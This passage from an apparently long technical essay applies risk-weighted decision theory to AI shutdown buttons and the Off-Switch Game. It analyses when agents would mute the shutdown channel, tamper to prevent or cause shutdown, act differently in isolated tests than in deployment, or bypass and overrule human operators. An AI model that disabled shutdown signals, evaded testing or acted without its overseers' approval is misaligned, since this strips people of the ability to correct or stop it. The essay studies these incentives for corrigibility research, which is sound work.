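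If the overseers don't offer this, the agent may keep itself ignorant, for instance by muting the channel that carries the button's signal. This is harmless if pressing the button cuts the power directly. But if the agent has to receive the signal and then stop, muting the channel disables the button. An agent with no wish to keep running could therefore stop responding to shutdown commands, because it expects that learning it is allowed to continue would lead it to make choices it now wants to avoid.

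A message telling the agent that nobody will shut it down tonight has the same effect as news from the button, so this agent would rather not read it. Overseers usually want an agent to read its messages and know its own situation, and they would have trouble distinguishing this avoidance from a fault or evasiveness.

### Letting the risk function change

Briggs considered another remedy, in which Rhoda's risk function changes when she learns something. The natural version keeps the weights that the outcomes had at the start. These are 0.0199 for the destroyed work and 0.01 for the doubled work, the same as for Rhoda's losing and winning tickets. If nobody presses the button, only these two outcomes of the bold plan remain. Dividing each weight by their total gives the doubled work a weight of 0.01/0.0299, or about 0.33, instead of the 0.83 that r(p) = p² would give it. The bold plan is then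 worth about 669, and the agent keeps to the safe plan without acting against its preferences.

An agent that foresees this change values Leave at 1000, so it has no reason to get itself shut down. The old weights reproduce the old ranking of plans, so the agent does the same thing to the button as under resolute choice, and the protection ends at the same press probability.

The difficulty is that the weights this method gives, including the 0.33, depend on what a press would have brought. The doubled work counts for so little here because a press would have brought 1000, which lies between the bold plan's two outcomes.

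| What a press would have brought | Weight on the good outcome | Value of the bold plan | Choice if nobody presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1,653 | Bold |
| 1000 | 0.33 | 669 | Safe |
| 2000 | 0.90 | 1,809 | Bold |

In all three rows, the agent knows that nobody has pressed the button, and it faces the same two plans with the same odds. The rows differ only in an outcome that can no longer happen. The earlier chance of a press also matters. If a press would have brought 1000 but had a probability of only 0.5, the weight would be 0.70 and the agent would choose the bold plan.

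This would make the agent hard to oversee. Suppose the operators change their shutdown procedure so that it no longer saves the work. On evenings when nobody presses the button, the agent now takes risks it used to avoid. Someone who tested the agent only while it was running could find nothing in the test to explain the change. To predict how carefully the agent will work, they would need to know what it thinks a press would have led to and how likely it had thought a press was.

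Economists have met the same problem when updating rank-dependent preferences. In *Iterated Expectations under Rank-Dependent Expected Utility and Model Consistency*, Stomper and Vierø (2015) have the agent compare its remaining options as if some "benchmark" outcome would have followed from the event that didn't happen. They find that only benchmarks that put either the best or the worst possible outcome in each state are sure to leave the agent with preferences that a single new risk function can describe. A benchmark of 1000 doesn't qualify here. The agent that keeps its old weights gives the better outcome of the bold plan a weight of 0.33, but it would give the better outcome a weight of 0.83 if it had the same odds between 2000 and 3000, so it no longer has one risk function for all its choices.

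The benchmarks that do qualify don't keep the agent on the safe plan. Each assigns the best outcome to some of the states in which the button is pressed and the worst outcome to the rest. If these outcomes are taken to be 2000 and 0, the weight on the doubled work is between 0.83 and 0.90 whichever way the states are divided, and the agent chooses the bold plan. With this method, a designer can therefore have an agent with a single, well-behaved risk function after each piece of news or an agent that keeps to the safe plan, but not both.

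Stomper and Vierø quote an earlier paper in which Sarin and Wakker accept that giving up separability makes forgone outcomes relevant. Separability is the property that lets an EU maximizer ignore them. A similar dependence on the past appears in work on people who dislike unknown odds. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff find rules that let such people learn from any event without abandoning their plans. The rules depend on which options the person had and which one they chose, as well as on what they learned.

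Machine-learning researchers have built agents that change their attitude to risk in this way. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) uses conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes that make up a given share of the total probability. An agent that considers only the worst 10% is a limiting case of a risk-avoidant REU maximizer, with an r that is 0 up to a probability of 0.9 and then rises in a straight line to 1.

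In their example, this agent has a 90% chance of getting 2 and a 10% chance of reaching a second choice, between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. At the start, it values the plan that includes the gamble at 0.7 and the plan that includes the sure 0 at 0, so it plans to gamble. When it reaches the second choice, the same rule values the gamble at −2, so it abandons its plan and takes the 0. The agent with the button changed in the opposite direction, from a safe plan to a risky choice. An overseer who knows only that r is convex therefore can't predict whether an agent will depart from its plan by taking more risk or less.

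Gagne and Dayan's "precommitted" agent avoids this by adjusting its risk level after each chance event. It starts with all its weight on the worst tenth of cases, which are exactly the cases where it reaches the second choice. Once there, it considers everything that can follow, as an EU maximizer would, and takes the gamble. Their simulation of a grid with lava along the bottom shows how the agent's behavior depends on its history. A precommitted agent that gets knocked down to the bottom row continues towards its goal along the edge of the lava, while one that started in that row with the same initial risk level would give up and head for the exit.

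### Valuing one stage at a time

A risk-avoidant agent is also consistent over time if it values each branch separately before it considers the button press, because its later self uses the same values.

In the end-of-day example, such an agent with r(p) = p² assigns a utility of 1,653 to running and 1,000 to shutdown. It values each option at 1,000 plus the difference of 653 multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance that nobody presses the button. Leave is worth 1,007.9, Prevent 1,026.1 and Cause 1,000, so the agent chooses Prevent. The same utilities, beliefs and risk function can lead to Cause, Leave or Prevent, depending only on how the agent plans.

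| How the agent plans, with r(p) = p² | Choice if tampering costs 1 | If nobody presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Cause | Never arises |
| Resolute | Leave | Safe plan |
| Naive | Leave | Bold plan |
| One stage at a time | Prevent | Bold plan |

Agents of this last kind can also be far more cautious than their risk level suggests. Gagne and Dayan extend their example with a loss of 5 that occurs only if three events, each with a 10% chance, all happen after the agent reaches the second choice. From that point, the probability of the loss is one in a thousand. But at each stage the agent considers only the worst 10% of cases, which is exactly the bad branch. At the start, it therefore weighs the loss of 5 as if it were certain, and accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid it.

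Consistency doesn't stop such an agent from avoiding information either. With r(p) = p², the agent values a coin flip for 100 or nothing at 25. Suppose an interim report will raise the chance of success to 3/4 or lower it to 1/4, with equal probability. The agent would then value the gamble at 56.25 or 6.25, so it values the prospect of getting the report at 6.25 + 0.25 × 50 = 18.75. It would give up as much as 6.25 not to see the report, even if it could do nothing in response.

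*Depth or Description?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that decide whether to gather information before they act, reports the same tendency. Informative questions spread out the values of what might come next, and a planner that applies risk aversion at every step penalizes that spread. A mildly risk-averse planner therefore asked fewer questions and then took the bold action unprotected. At the stricter of two risk settings, planning this way improved the worst results by 0.024 with one step of lookahead and 0.040 with two, but lowered average results by 0.027 and 0.037.

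## Why the incentive depends on what else is at stake

Briggs's second criticism of REU theory applies even to a single choice. Because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the act's possible outcomes, the value of one part of an act depends on the rest of the act.

L2+, the Allais lottery with the bonus, pays 1 on ticket 1, 2001 on tickets 2 to 11 and 1001 on the rest. Rhoda values it at 991.1 before the draw and at about 1,654 once she knows that the ticket is among 1 to 11. If a sure amount x replaced the payoffs on tickets 1 to 11, the lottery would be worth x + 0.89² × (1001 − x) to her before the draw, which equals 991.1 when x is about 953. So she values the eleven tickets at about 953 before she learns anything and about 1,654 afterwards. If the other 89 tickets paid 3000, she would value the eleven at about 1,810 beforehand. Eulalie, the EU maximizer, values them at about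 1,819 both before and after, whatever the other tickets pay.

Briggs considers this a practical drawback. A "grand-world" version of a decision separates every outcome the agent cares about, and a "small-world" version lumps many of them together. Eulalie can turn the grand-world version into the small-world one by averaging, but Rhoda can't. In Briggs's example, someone is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping. The cursed yogurt's contribution to Rhoda's decision seems to depend on how good the uncursed one might be.

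Buchak replies that this is only partly true. A group of states is contiguous if it includes every state whose utility lies between the group's worst and best. In the example, every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so both groups are contiguous, and Rhoda can work out separately what each contributes. A nicer topping on the uncursed yogurt doesn't change what the cursed states contribute. She can't do the same for the "topping" and "no topping" states, because each group has an outcome that falls between two outcomes of the other. Buchak thinks this fits ordinary judgement, since a buyer should think mainly about the curse.

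Even then, Rhoda can't value a contiguous group of outcomes as a separate gamble. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) describe a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2, which an agent with r(p) = p² values at 5/9. This agent values an even chance of 0 or 1 at 1/4 by itself, but replacing the two lower outcomes with 1/4 lowers the gamble's value to 4/9. Replacing them with 3/8 preserves its value.

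For a shutdown button, the natural groups are the states in which the agent keeps running and those in which people shut it down. In the database example, the running states aren't contiguous, because shutdown is worth 50, which falls between the 0 and 100 that running can yield. Even where both groups are contiguous, Buchak's result assumes their probabilities are fixed, and tampering changes them. Suppose running is worth a sure 100 and shutdown is worth 0 or 40 with equal probability. With r(p) = p², the sure amount that could replace the shutdown gamble without changing the overall value is 19.5 at a press probability of 0.1, 16.7 at 0.5 and 10 if a press is certain. An engineer who stored a single value for shutdown would miscalculate how much the agent gains by tampering, but would still correctly conclude that it gains, since running is always better here.

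### Gambles that the button doesn't affect

Most agents have something else at stake. Suppose again that running is worth 100, shutdown is worth 0 and the press probability is 0.1. With nothing else at stake, the agent with r(p) = p² would give up as much as 19 to remove the chance of a press. Now suppose it also cares about another team's project, which will yield 0 or 1000 with equal probability whatever happens to the button. Prevent leaves the agent with 100 or 1100, which it values at 100 + 0.25 × 1000 = 350. Leave can yield 0, 100, 1000 or 1100, and the agent values it at

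0.95² × 100 + 0.5² × 900 + 0.45² × 100 = 335.5.

The difference is 14.5, so the project has reduced the incentive to tamper by almost a quarter.

The incentive depends on what else is at stake because the slope of r varies with probability. Without the project, Prevent raises the chance of getting the 100 from 0.9 to 1, where the curve p² has an average slope of 1.9. With the project, half the improvement comes from raising the chance of at least 100 from 0.95 to 1, where the average slope is 1.95. The other half comes from raising the chance of 1100 from 0.45 to 0.5, where the average slope is 0.95, so the overall average falls to 1.45. A background with more possible results spreads the improvement over more of the curve. Every risk function has an average slope of 1 over the whole range from 0 to 1, because r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, so the amount the agent would give up approaches 10, the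 same as for an EU maximizer.

With n equally likely background results at least 100 apart, the agent with r(p) = p² would give up 10 + 9/n.

| Equally likely background results | EU | r(p) = p² | r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing else at stake) | 10 | 19 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 14.5 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.1 | 9.3 |

The background has to be smooth as well as wide. If the project yielded 0 or a million, the figure would still be 14.5. A normally distributed background with the original project's standard deviation of 500 lowers it to 10.5.

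*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves a related result for anyone who respects stochastic dominance, a much broader group than REU maximizers. Such a person will choose like a risk-neutral agent when facing some suitable background risk. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) calculate how much background risk is enough. Many people refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. But if their wealth already varies according to a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal one, a standard deviation of $156 is enough for accepting the gamble to stochastically dominate refusing it.

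If the background risk has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 360, their theorem implies that every REU maximizer would give up 8 to remove the 10% chance of a press and none would give up 12, however convex or concave its risk function. Unless the agent's losses are bounded, the theorem requires the background's lower tail to be thick enough, because an agent with an extremely convex risk function cares about little besides that tail. A normal distribution's tail is too thin.

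In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) uses the same effect to defend stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice. Given enough background uncertainty, stochastic dominance has most of the plausible implications of expected utility theory but avoids most of that theory's problems with tiny chances of enormous prizes.

### Whether REU still explains Allais's choices

Thoma and Weisberg use background risk to attack the main motivation for Buchak's theory. They point out that even a guaranteed $1 million leaves the outcome uncertain, because the winner's life may still go well or badly. They replace each prize in Allais's lotteries with a normal distribution around its utility, taken to be 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the agent with r(p) = p² values the "safe" million at 0.887 and the riskier lottery at 0.900. The agent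 now chooses as an EU maximizer would in both of Allais's problems.

Thoma and Weisberg searched for other exponents that would restore the common choices and found none between 1 and 10. If the standard deviation is reduced to 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 do restore them. But a person with that little uncertainty would be almost sure that life with the million would turn out better than the life they had expected without it. Thoma and Weisberg find that absurd, since illness or a lawsuit could easily cancel the gain.

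One of the two answers Buchak (2017) offers in *Replies to Commentators* is that the distributions should be skewed, because a million dollars makes the worst possibilities much less likely. With enough skew, and a utility of 1.3 for $5 million, r(p) = p² yields the common choices for spreads of up to 0.17. This helps less than it appears to, because 0.17 is a scale parameter, and a normal distribution with that scale and that much skew has a standard deviation of only about 0.106.

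The other answer is that Allais's lotteries are a thought experiment, and people who consider them ignore the chance that a million dollars might leave them worse off. REU captures their reasoning about that simplified choice. If they actually face the more complicated choice, which includes that chance, they are misapplying their reasoning and REU should not support it. This seems a fair defence of REU as an account of what people find reasonable, but it is little help in predicting what an agent will do, because a deployed agent faces the complicated choice.

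Buchak and these critics agree that REU should be applied only to grand-world decisions. Thoma and Weisberg add that an agent who has to simplify would do better to maximize expected utility in the small-world version, since lumping outcomes together doesn't change EU, and maximizing it leads to nearly the same choices as REU in the grand-world version. So an engineer who wanted an agent to follow Buchak's theory, but couldn't model everything the agent cared about, might come closer to that goal by building an EU maximizer.

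### Testing an agent on an isolated button

A developer might test how an agent treats its shutdown button in a simulation where nothing else is at stake. If the agent is an REU maximizer, the result may not carry over to deployment.

The agent described earlier can accept an orderly shutdown worth a certain 85, or disable the button for a 90% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of nothing. With r(p) = p², it values tampering at 81, so it leaves the button alone in the test. In deployment, where the other team's project is also at stake, it values the orderly shutdown at 335 and tampering at 335.5, so it tampers. If the payoffs are swapped, so that disabling the button gives the certain 85 and the shutdown gives the gamble, the agent tampers in the test but not in deployment.

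Background risk can also change whether an agent tampers to cause shutdown or to prevent it. In the database example without background risk, the agent with r(p) = p² prefers certain shutdown, worth 50, to certain running, worth 36, and it chooses Cause if it can raise the press probability far enough. With three equally likely background results at least 100 apart, it prefers running by 2. With five or more, its value keeps falling as the press probability rises from 0 to 1, so it always chooses Prevent. Testers who had seen this agent seek shutdown without background risk would wrongly expect it to do the same here.

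The same effect makes utility indifference easier to achieve. When running yielded 100 or 0 with equal probability and shutdown yielded a fixed reward of 50, this agent gained 25 by making sure the button was pressed. With ten background results, it gains only 2.5. A reward designed for an EU maximizer may therefore work tolerably well in deployment even if it failed in the test.

All of this assumes that the agent takes the background into account, which people often don't. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million. 71% of them turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550, although ordinary movements in their investments would be far larger than either amount. Economists call this narrow framing. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) suggests that it happens because the gamble at hand is easier to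 bring to mind than background wealth. Its example is a person who always rejects an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,050 but accepts one of losing $20,000 or gaining $80,050.

An AI agent might frame its choices narrowly if it learned how to choose from people, or if engineers had it evaluate one decision at a time. A test on an isolated button would then predict its behaviour better. But most agents that frame narrowly make choices that, taken together, are stochastically dominated, so a capable agent or its developers would have some reason to stop the narrow framing.

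### When shutdown decides most of what the agent values

Independent background risk makes little difference when the button's stakes are much larger. With the same normal background (standard deviation 500) and press probability of 0.1, the agent with r(p) = p² would give up 10.5% of what running is worth if that is 100, 14.4% if it is 1,000 and 18.5% if it is 10,000. An EU maximizer would give up 10% in each case. The risk function therefore matters most for an agent that would lose nearly everything it values if people shut it down.

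Only things that shutdown would leave unchanged count as background here. An agent's future projects may be very uncertain, but if shutdown would end them, they are part of the outcome in which the agent keeps running. This limits how far Thoma's long-run argument applies to the button, because the gambles in a long series serve as background for each other, and a shutdown would cancel the remaining ones.

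Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, defends risk aversion against such arguments by listing cases where they fail, including decisions with particularly high stakes and decisions near the end of life. An agent's choice about its own shutdown button could easily fit both descriptions.

The background must also be independent of the button, which is doubtful if people press it when things are going badly. Suppose the overall press probability is still 0.1, but people press only if the other team's project has failed. The agent with r(p) = p² would then give up 19 to remove the chance of a press, the same as it would without the other project. If people press only after the project succeeds, the figure is 9. With a wide, smooth background, the figure ranges from 19 if presses come only in the worst tenth of cases to 1 if they come only in the best tenth. An EU maximizer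 would give up 10 in every case. So an agent that expects its operators to press the button mainly in bad times keeps the full incentive to tamper, however much else it has at stake.

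## Whether a risk-weighted agent defers to a human holding the switch

In most of the examples so far, a button press carried no information about whether the agent's work was worth continuing. But people usually have a reason for switching a machine off, and an agent that wanted to help them could treat their decision as evidence about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent of this kind.

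### The Off-Switch Game

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot wants to maximize the human's utility but isn't sure what the human wants. It is considering an action that would give the human utility U, where shutdown has utility 0. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch or otherwise bypassing human oversight. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

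A rational human who knows U lets the action go ahead unless U is negative. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. This is better than switching off because the robot keeps the good cases, and better than acting because it avoids the bad ones. For an EU robot, the advantage of deferring over its next-best option is the smaller of these two gains:

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0)}.

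The robot's incentive to defer is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot can be highly confident that the action is good and still prefer to defer.

If the human presses the switch at random, deferring is just a mixture of acting and shutdown, so an EU robot never prefers it to both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human between these extremes, who errs mostly when little is at stake. Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows the action, and call it a correction when the human goes against the robot's own best guess. Then

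Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction).

The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions follow U closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were unrelated to U. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is sure of its task and has a passenger with poor judgement, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is boundedly rational, a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

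Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants does less useful work.

### Good's theorem and Neth's objection

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an EU maximizer never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free information before choosing. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, highlights another forerunner from 1931.

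For the proof, suppose that an agent will learn which of several events E has happened. The expected utility of any act f is the average of its expected utilities given each E, weighted by the probabilities of those events. An agent that learns E first can pick the best act for each one, so every term in the average is at least as high as it would have been with f. Learning is strictly better if some possible result would make the agent switch to an act it then strictly prefers.

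The first step of this proof fails for an REU maximizer, because the REU of an act isn't generally the average of its REUs given each event. Ye explains in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that Wakker showed in 1988 how violations of Independence lead to refusals of free information, like Rhoda's in Briggs's Problem 2.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) challenges the Off-Switch Game by arguing that if deferring is a way of learning what people want, a robot that sometimes avoids learning may not defer. Neth says designers might reasonably choose risk-weighted expected utility, among other theories, because many people are sensitive to risk and might want their AI agents to be too. A referee suggested that if such agents are dangerous, perhaps nobody should build them. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but considers giving them up a significant loss.

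The objection also applies to EU robots. Good assumed that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, by conditionalization. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable, so a sophisticated robot would know that its updating might go wrong. Neth argues that a robot with any such doubt must reject free information in some situations.

Neth's other main point is that people send misleading signals when they lie about their preferences, deceive themselves, or are misheard. In a footnote, Neth separates two versions of the game, and the difference matters a great deal for REU robots. In one, the human's decision takes effect automatically, and misleading signals can stop the robot from deferring. In the other, the robot hears the decision and then does whatever it judges to have the highest value, and aversion to information can stop it from deferring.

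### When the human's decision takes effect automatically

If the human knows the utility U of acting and decides rationally, deferring yields the higher of U and 0, the utility of shutdown, in every state. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or shutting down, so every REU robot defers. The risk function affects only how much the robot gains by deferring.

Neth's example, adapted from Stuart Russell, is a robot assistant that could book its user an expensive hotel. In one version, the robot thinks the user's utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. In the other, the range is −10 to 90.

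| | EU | r(p) = p² | r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range −40 to 60: book at once | 10 | −6.7 | 26.7 |
| Range −40 to 60: defer | 18 | 7.2 | 31.0 |
| Range −10 to 90: book at once | 40 | 23.3 | 56.7 |
| Range −10 to 90: defer | 40.5 | 24.3 | 56.9 |

The same holds when the robot is free to overrule a perfectly informed user. If the user approves the hotel, the robot knows that it is at least as good as doing nothing, and if the user rejects it, the robot knows that it is worse, so the robot follows the answer whatever its risk function. Neth's argument about information therefore requires a human who might be wrong, so it doesn't affect the original game.

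Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not they would like the hotel. With the range −10 to 90, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e to an EU robot. This falls below the 40 from booking at once when e exceeds about 1.2%, as Neth calculates. For a robot with r(p) = p², deferring is worth

24.3(1 − e)² − e + e²/30,

which falls below 23.3 when e exceeds about 2.0%. With r(p) = √p, the limit is about 0.9%. At an error rate of 1.5%, only the risk-avoidant robot would leave the decision to the user.

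This ordering holds for any human who makes any pattern of mistakes, provided that shutdown has a fixed payoff. Call that payoff z. Deferring can only replace some of the action's outcomes with z. It therefore raises (or leaves unchanged) the chance of reaching any level up to z, and lowers (or leaves unchanged) the chance of reaching any level above z. Write A(x) and D(x) for the chances of getting at least x by acting and by deferring, and c for A(z), the chance that the action is at least as good as shutdown. Then

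- at levels up to z, D(x) ≥ A(x) ≥ c;
- at levels above z, D(x) ≤ A(x) ≤ c.

So the improvements all occur at probabilities of c or more, and the losses all occur at probabilities of c or less. Let m be the slope of r at c. A convex r is at least this steep above c and at most this steep below it, so it magnifies the improvements at least m times and the losses at most m times. Adding up over all the levels gives

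REU(defer) − REU(act) ≥ m × [EU(defer) − EU(act)].

If an EU robot prefers deferring to acting, so does any risk-avoidant robot with the same beliefs and utilities. In the hotel example with a perfect user, c is 0.9, and the slope of p² at that point is 1.8. The EU robot gains 0.5 by deferring, so the risk-avoidant robot must gain at least 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. Its actual gain is about 0.97. A concave r reverses the inequality, so a risk-inclined robot acts at once whenever an EU robot would.

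Risk avoidance may make a robot only slightly more deferential. Neth worries about a robot whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that people would want the plan, which would then be worth 100, and thinks there is a 1% chance that they would hate it, which would make it worth −1,000. An EU robot defers if the human's error rate is at most 9.2%. The limit is 9.6% for the risk-avoidant robot and 9.0% for the risk-inclined one. These limits are close because, when the robot is this confident, the disasters it avoids by deferring and most of the successes it might lose lie on the part of the curve close to certainty, where r magnifies both about equally.

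The proof also leaves open whether the robot would rather switch itself off than defer. A risk-avoidant robot may, because shutdown has a certain outcome and deferring to a fallible human is a gamble. With the range −40 to 60, the EU robot stops deferring at an error rate of about 31% and the risk-inclined robot at about 21%, and both then book the hotel. The risk-avoidant robot with r(p) = p² stops deferring at about 26%, but switches itself off instead of booking. A user would probably find this annoying, but would not lose control of the robot.

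### When the robot can overrule the human

A robot that hears the user's answer and then decides for itself will sometimes ignore a rejection. With the range −10 to 90, an EU robot overrules the user when the error rate is above 1.2%. This is the same limit as before, but for REU robots the two limits differ.

| | EU | r(p) = p² | r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers a binding decision to booking at once, up to an error rate of | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
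| Obeys a rejection it could overrule, up to an error rate of | 1.2% | 6.9% | 0.03% |

When the user's error rate is between 2.0% and 6.9%, the robot with r(p) = p² doesn't ask, because it would obey a rejection. At an error rate of 5%, for example, booking at once is worth 23.3. If the robot asked and the user said no, it would put the chance that the user was mistaken at 32%. Booking would then be worth about −2.2, so the robot would do nothing. Asking therefore leads to the same outcomes as making the user's decision binding, and those are worth only 21.9 at the outset. The robot would give up as much as 1.4 to avoid asking.

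Buchak's explanation of Rhoda's refusal, which goes back to *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), is that true information can mislead, and it applies here too. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, say more exactly that evidence misleads an agent, in the practical sense, if it justifies an act that turns out worse than what the agent would have done without it. Almost any evidence that could change a decision could mislead in this way.

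In the hotel example at a 5% error rate, there is a 4.5% chance that a wrong answer makes the user miss a stay they would have enjoyed, and a 9.5% chance that a correct one spares them a stay they would have disliked. A disliked stay has a utility of −10 at worst, while an enjoyable one averages 45, so mistaken rejections lose more expected utility than correct ones save. Before asking, when an enjoyable stay is likely, the risk-avoidant robot counts the enjoyment lost through a mistaken rejection at about 1.2 times its expected utility. After a rejection, an enjoyable stay is unlikely, so the robot counts the same enjoyment at only 0.2 times its expected utility.

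An REU robot with a concave r has the opposite problem. Between 0.03% and 0.9%, the robot with r(p) = √p would accept a binding decision from the user but ignore an answer it was free to overrule. Making the user's decision binding would therefore benefit both the user and the robot.

### How much control the human loses

An EU robot with the same beliefs would do no better than the risk-avoidant robot, whose refusal to ask looks like a serious failure of deference. At an error rate of 5%, the EU robot would ask, hear the rejection and book the hotel anyway.

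In general, when shutdown has a fixed payoff and the human can only approve or reject, a risk-avoidant robot never acts without asking in order to escape a rejection that an EU robot would have obeyed. If an EU robot would obey a rejection, the action then has no more expected utility than shutdown. A risk-avoidant robot never values a gamble above its expected utility, so it would obey too. If it would also follow an approval, asking leads to the same outcomes as a binding decision, and by the earlier proof the robot prefers those to acting at once. If it would switch off even after an approval, the action is worth less to it than shutdown whichever answer the human gives. Acting without asking is a mixture of the gamble it would face after an approval and the one it would face after a rejection. An agent with a convex r never ranks a mixture above the better of its parts, so the robot wouldn't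 act.

In practice, though, the user of the EU robot at least gets to object, and may then take other steps. The user of the risk-avoidant robot may not learn about the hotel until the robot has booked it. That user could have prevented the booking by objecting unprompted, if the robot hadn't already muted the channel.

The robot's refusal to ask also depends on the assumption of sophisticated choice. Ye argues that more evidence is never worse for a resolute agent, which is certain to follow whichever plan looked best before the evidence came in. Such an agent can always plan to ignore what it learns. A resolute robot with r(p) = p² and a 5% error rate would therefore be willing to ask, but its best plan is to book the hotel whatever the user answers. A naive robot might ask with the same plan in mind, then change its mind after a rejection and obey.

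Even if the robot were made to value knowledge for its own sake, it might still refuse to ask the human. Buchak had left open the possibility that avoiding evidence can be practically rational but still wrong for someone who only wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this separation fails. If an agent cares only about accuracy but pursues it with the same convex r that it applies to everything else, avoiding evidence can be the best choice by its own standards.

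Buchak (2012) argues in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* that a person acts on faith if they take a risk on some claim and would rather commit to the act than look at further evidence first. In this sense, the robot that books without asking has faith that its user will like the hotel. Whether faith is rational depends partly on how conclusive the contrary evidence could be. The hotel example is consistent with this, since at an error rate of 1% a rejection is strong evidence and the risk-avoidant robot asks for the user's decision.

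### Refusing to ask and doing nothing

Risk-avoidant agents can also avoid information because it might tempt them to act. Kinney and Bright's *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* gives an example in which John can buy a train ticket for $50 or borrow his roommate's pass and be fined $250 if a conductor looks at it closely. John is white, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the conductors favour white passengers. If they do, the chance of a fine is 10%, and otherwise it is 50%. An EU maximizer would buy the ticket without more information, but would pay up to $5 to find out first whether the conductors are biased.

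Yong's *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance* works through a case with the same payoffs for John, an agent with r(p) = p². Finding out is worth −56.3 to him and remaining ignorant is worth −50, so he prefers not to know. If he learned of the bias, he would take the gamble, which he now considers a bad plan. The ticket corresponds to shutdown because it has a fixed payoff. A robot in John's position would switch itself off without asking its user, because the user might approve the gamble.

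Yong's main point is that such refusals are fragile. If r(p) = pᵏ, the agent refuses the information only when k is between about 1.3 and 2.1. Below that range, for example at k = 1.1, it accepts the information. Above 2.1, it wouldn't take the gamble even if it knew about the bias, so the information makes no difference to it.

The refusal also depends on how likely the agent is to need the information. If there is a 50% chance that the situation will arise, and the agent loses nothing otherwise, learning is worth −36.6 and not learning is worth −37.5. With r(p) = p², the agent wants to know whenever that chance is below about 61%. A robot that resembled this agent would be more willing to ask for standing instructions in advance than to ask for permission when the situation arose. Designers could use this by having the robot collect general guidance early.

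### When shutdown has uncertain consequences

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the utility of shutdown to 0 and say this loses no generality, which is correct for an EU robot because only the difference in utility between acting and shutdown matters in each state. An REU robot's choice can also depend on the utility levels, since they determine how the outcomes rank. Subtracting the utility of shutdown from every option in each state can therefore change what the robot prefers, unless that utility is the same in every state.

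Suppose a robot is partway through moving a company's records, and carrying on will certainly produce a result worth 50. Shutting it down triggers an automatic rollback, which is worth 100 if it works and 0 if it fails. The operator can inspect the backup. There is a 50% chance that it turns out to be useless, in which case the operator lets the robot carry on. Otherwise the operator finds that the rollback has a 75% chance of working, and switches the robot off.

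If the robot defers, it gets 50 with probability 0.5, 100 with probability 0.375 and 0 with probability 0.125.

| | EU | r(p) = p² | r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on without asking | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Defer | 62.5 | 45.3 | 77.4 |

Now only the risk-avoidant robot bypasses the operator, and it would give up as much as 4.7 to do so. This reverses the order in the hotel example, because here acting is the safe option and deferring is risky. When acting has a fixed payoff, a risk-avoidant robot will act at once whenever an EU robot would, and sometimes when an EU robot would defer.

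It makes no difference whether the robot can overrule the operator. If the robot learned that the rollback had a 75% chance of working, it would value shutdown at 56.25 and accept it. An operator with the same utilities and risk function would also press the switch. The two would therefore agree completely once the operator had inspected the backup, yet the robot still prefers to carry on without asking. This is a clear case of the failure that Neth predicted, and it can occur without any lies, mishearing or mistakes by the operator, as long as the operator knows more than the robot but doesn't know everything.

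If the inspection settled whether the rollback would work, the operator could choose the better outcome in every state, and every REU robot would defer again. They would also all defer if the rollback restored the records whenever the operator used it. A risk-avoidant robot's willingness to defer therefore depends on the reliability of the shutdown procedure as well as the operator's judgement. An operator who can't improve the procedure could instead compensate the robot after a failed rollback. Raising its utility in that case from 0 to 50 would leave it with at least 50 in every state, so it would defer whatever its risk function. But compensating it only after failures would give it less reason to keep the backup in good order.

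## How such an agent could be built, and whether present models resemble one

The simplest way to build an REU agent is to write the formula into a planner. The planner predicts each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities, sorts the outcomes from worst to best, and picks the option with the highest weighted sum.

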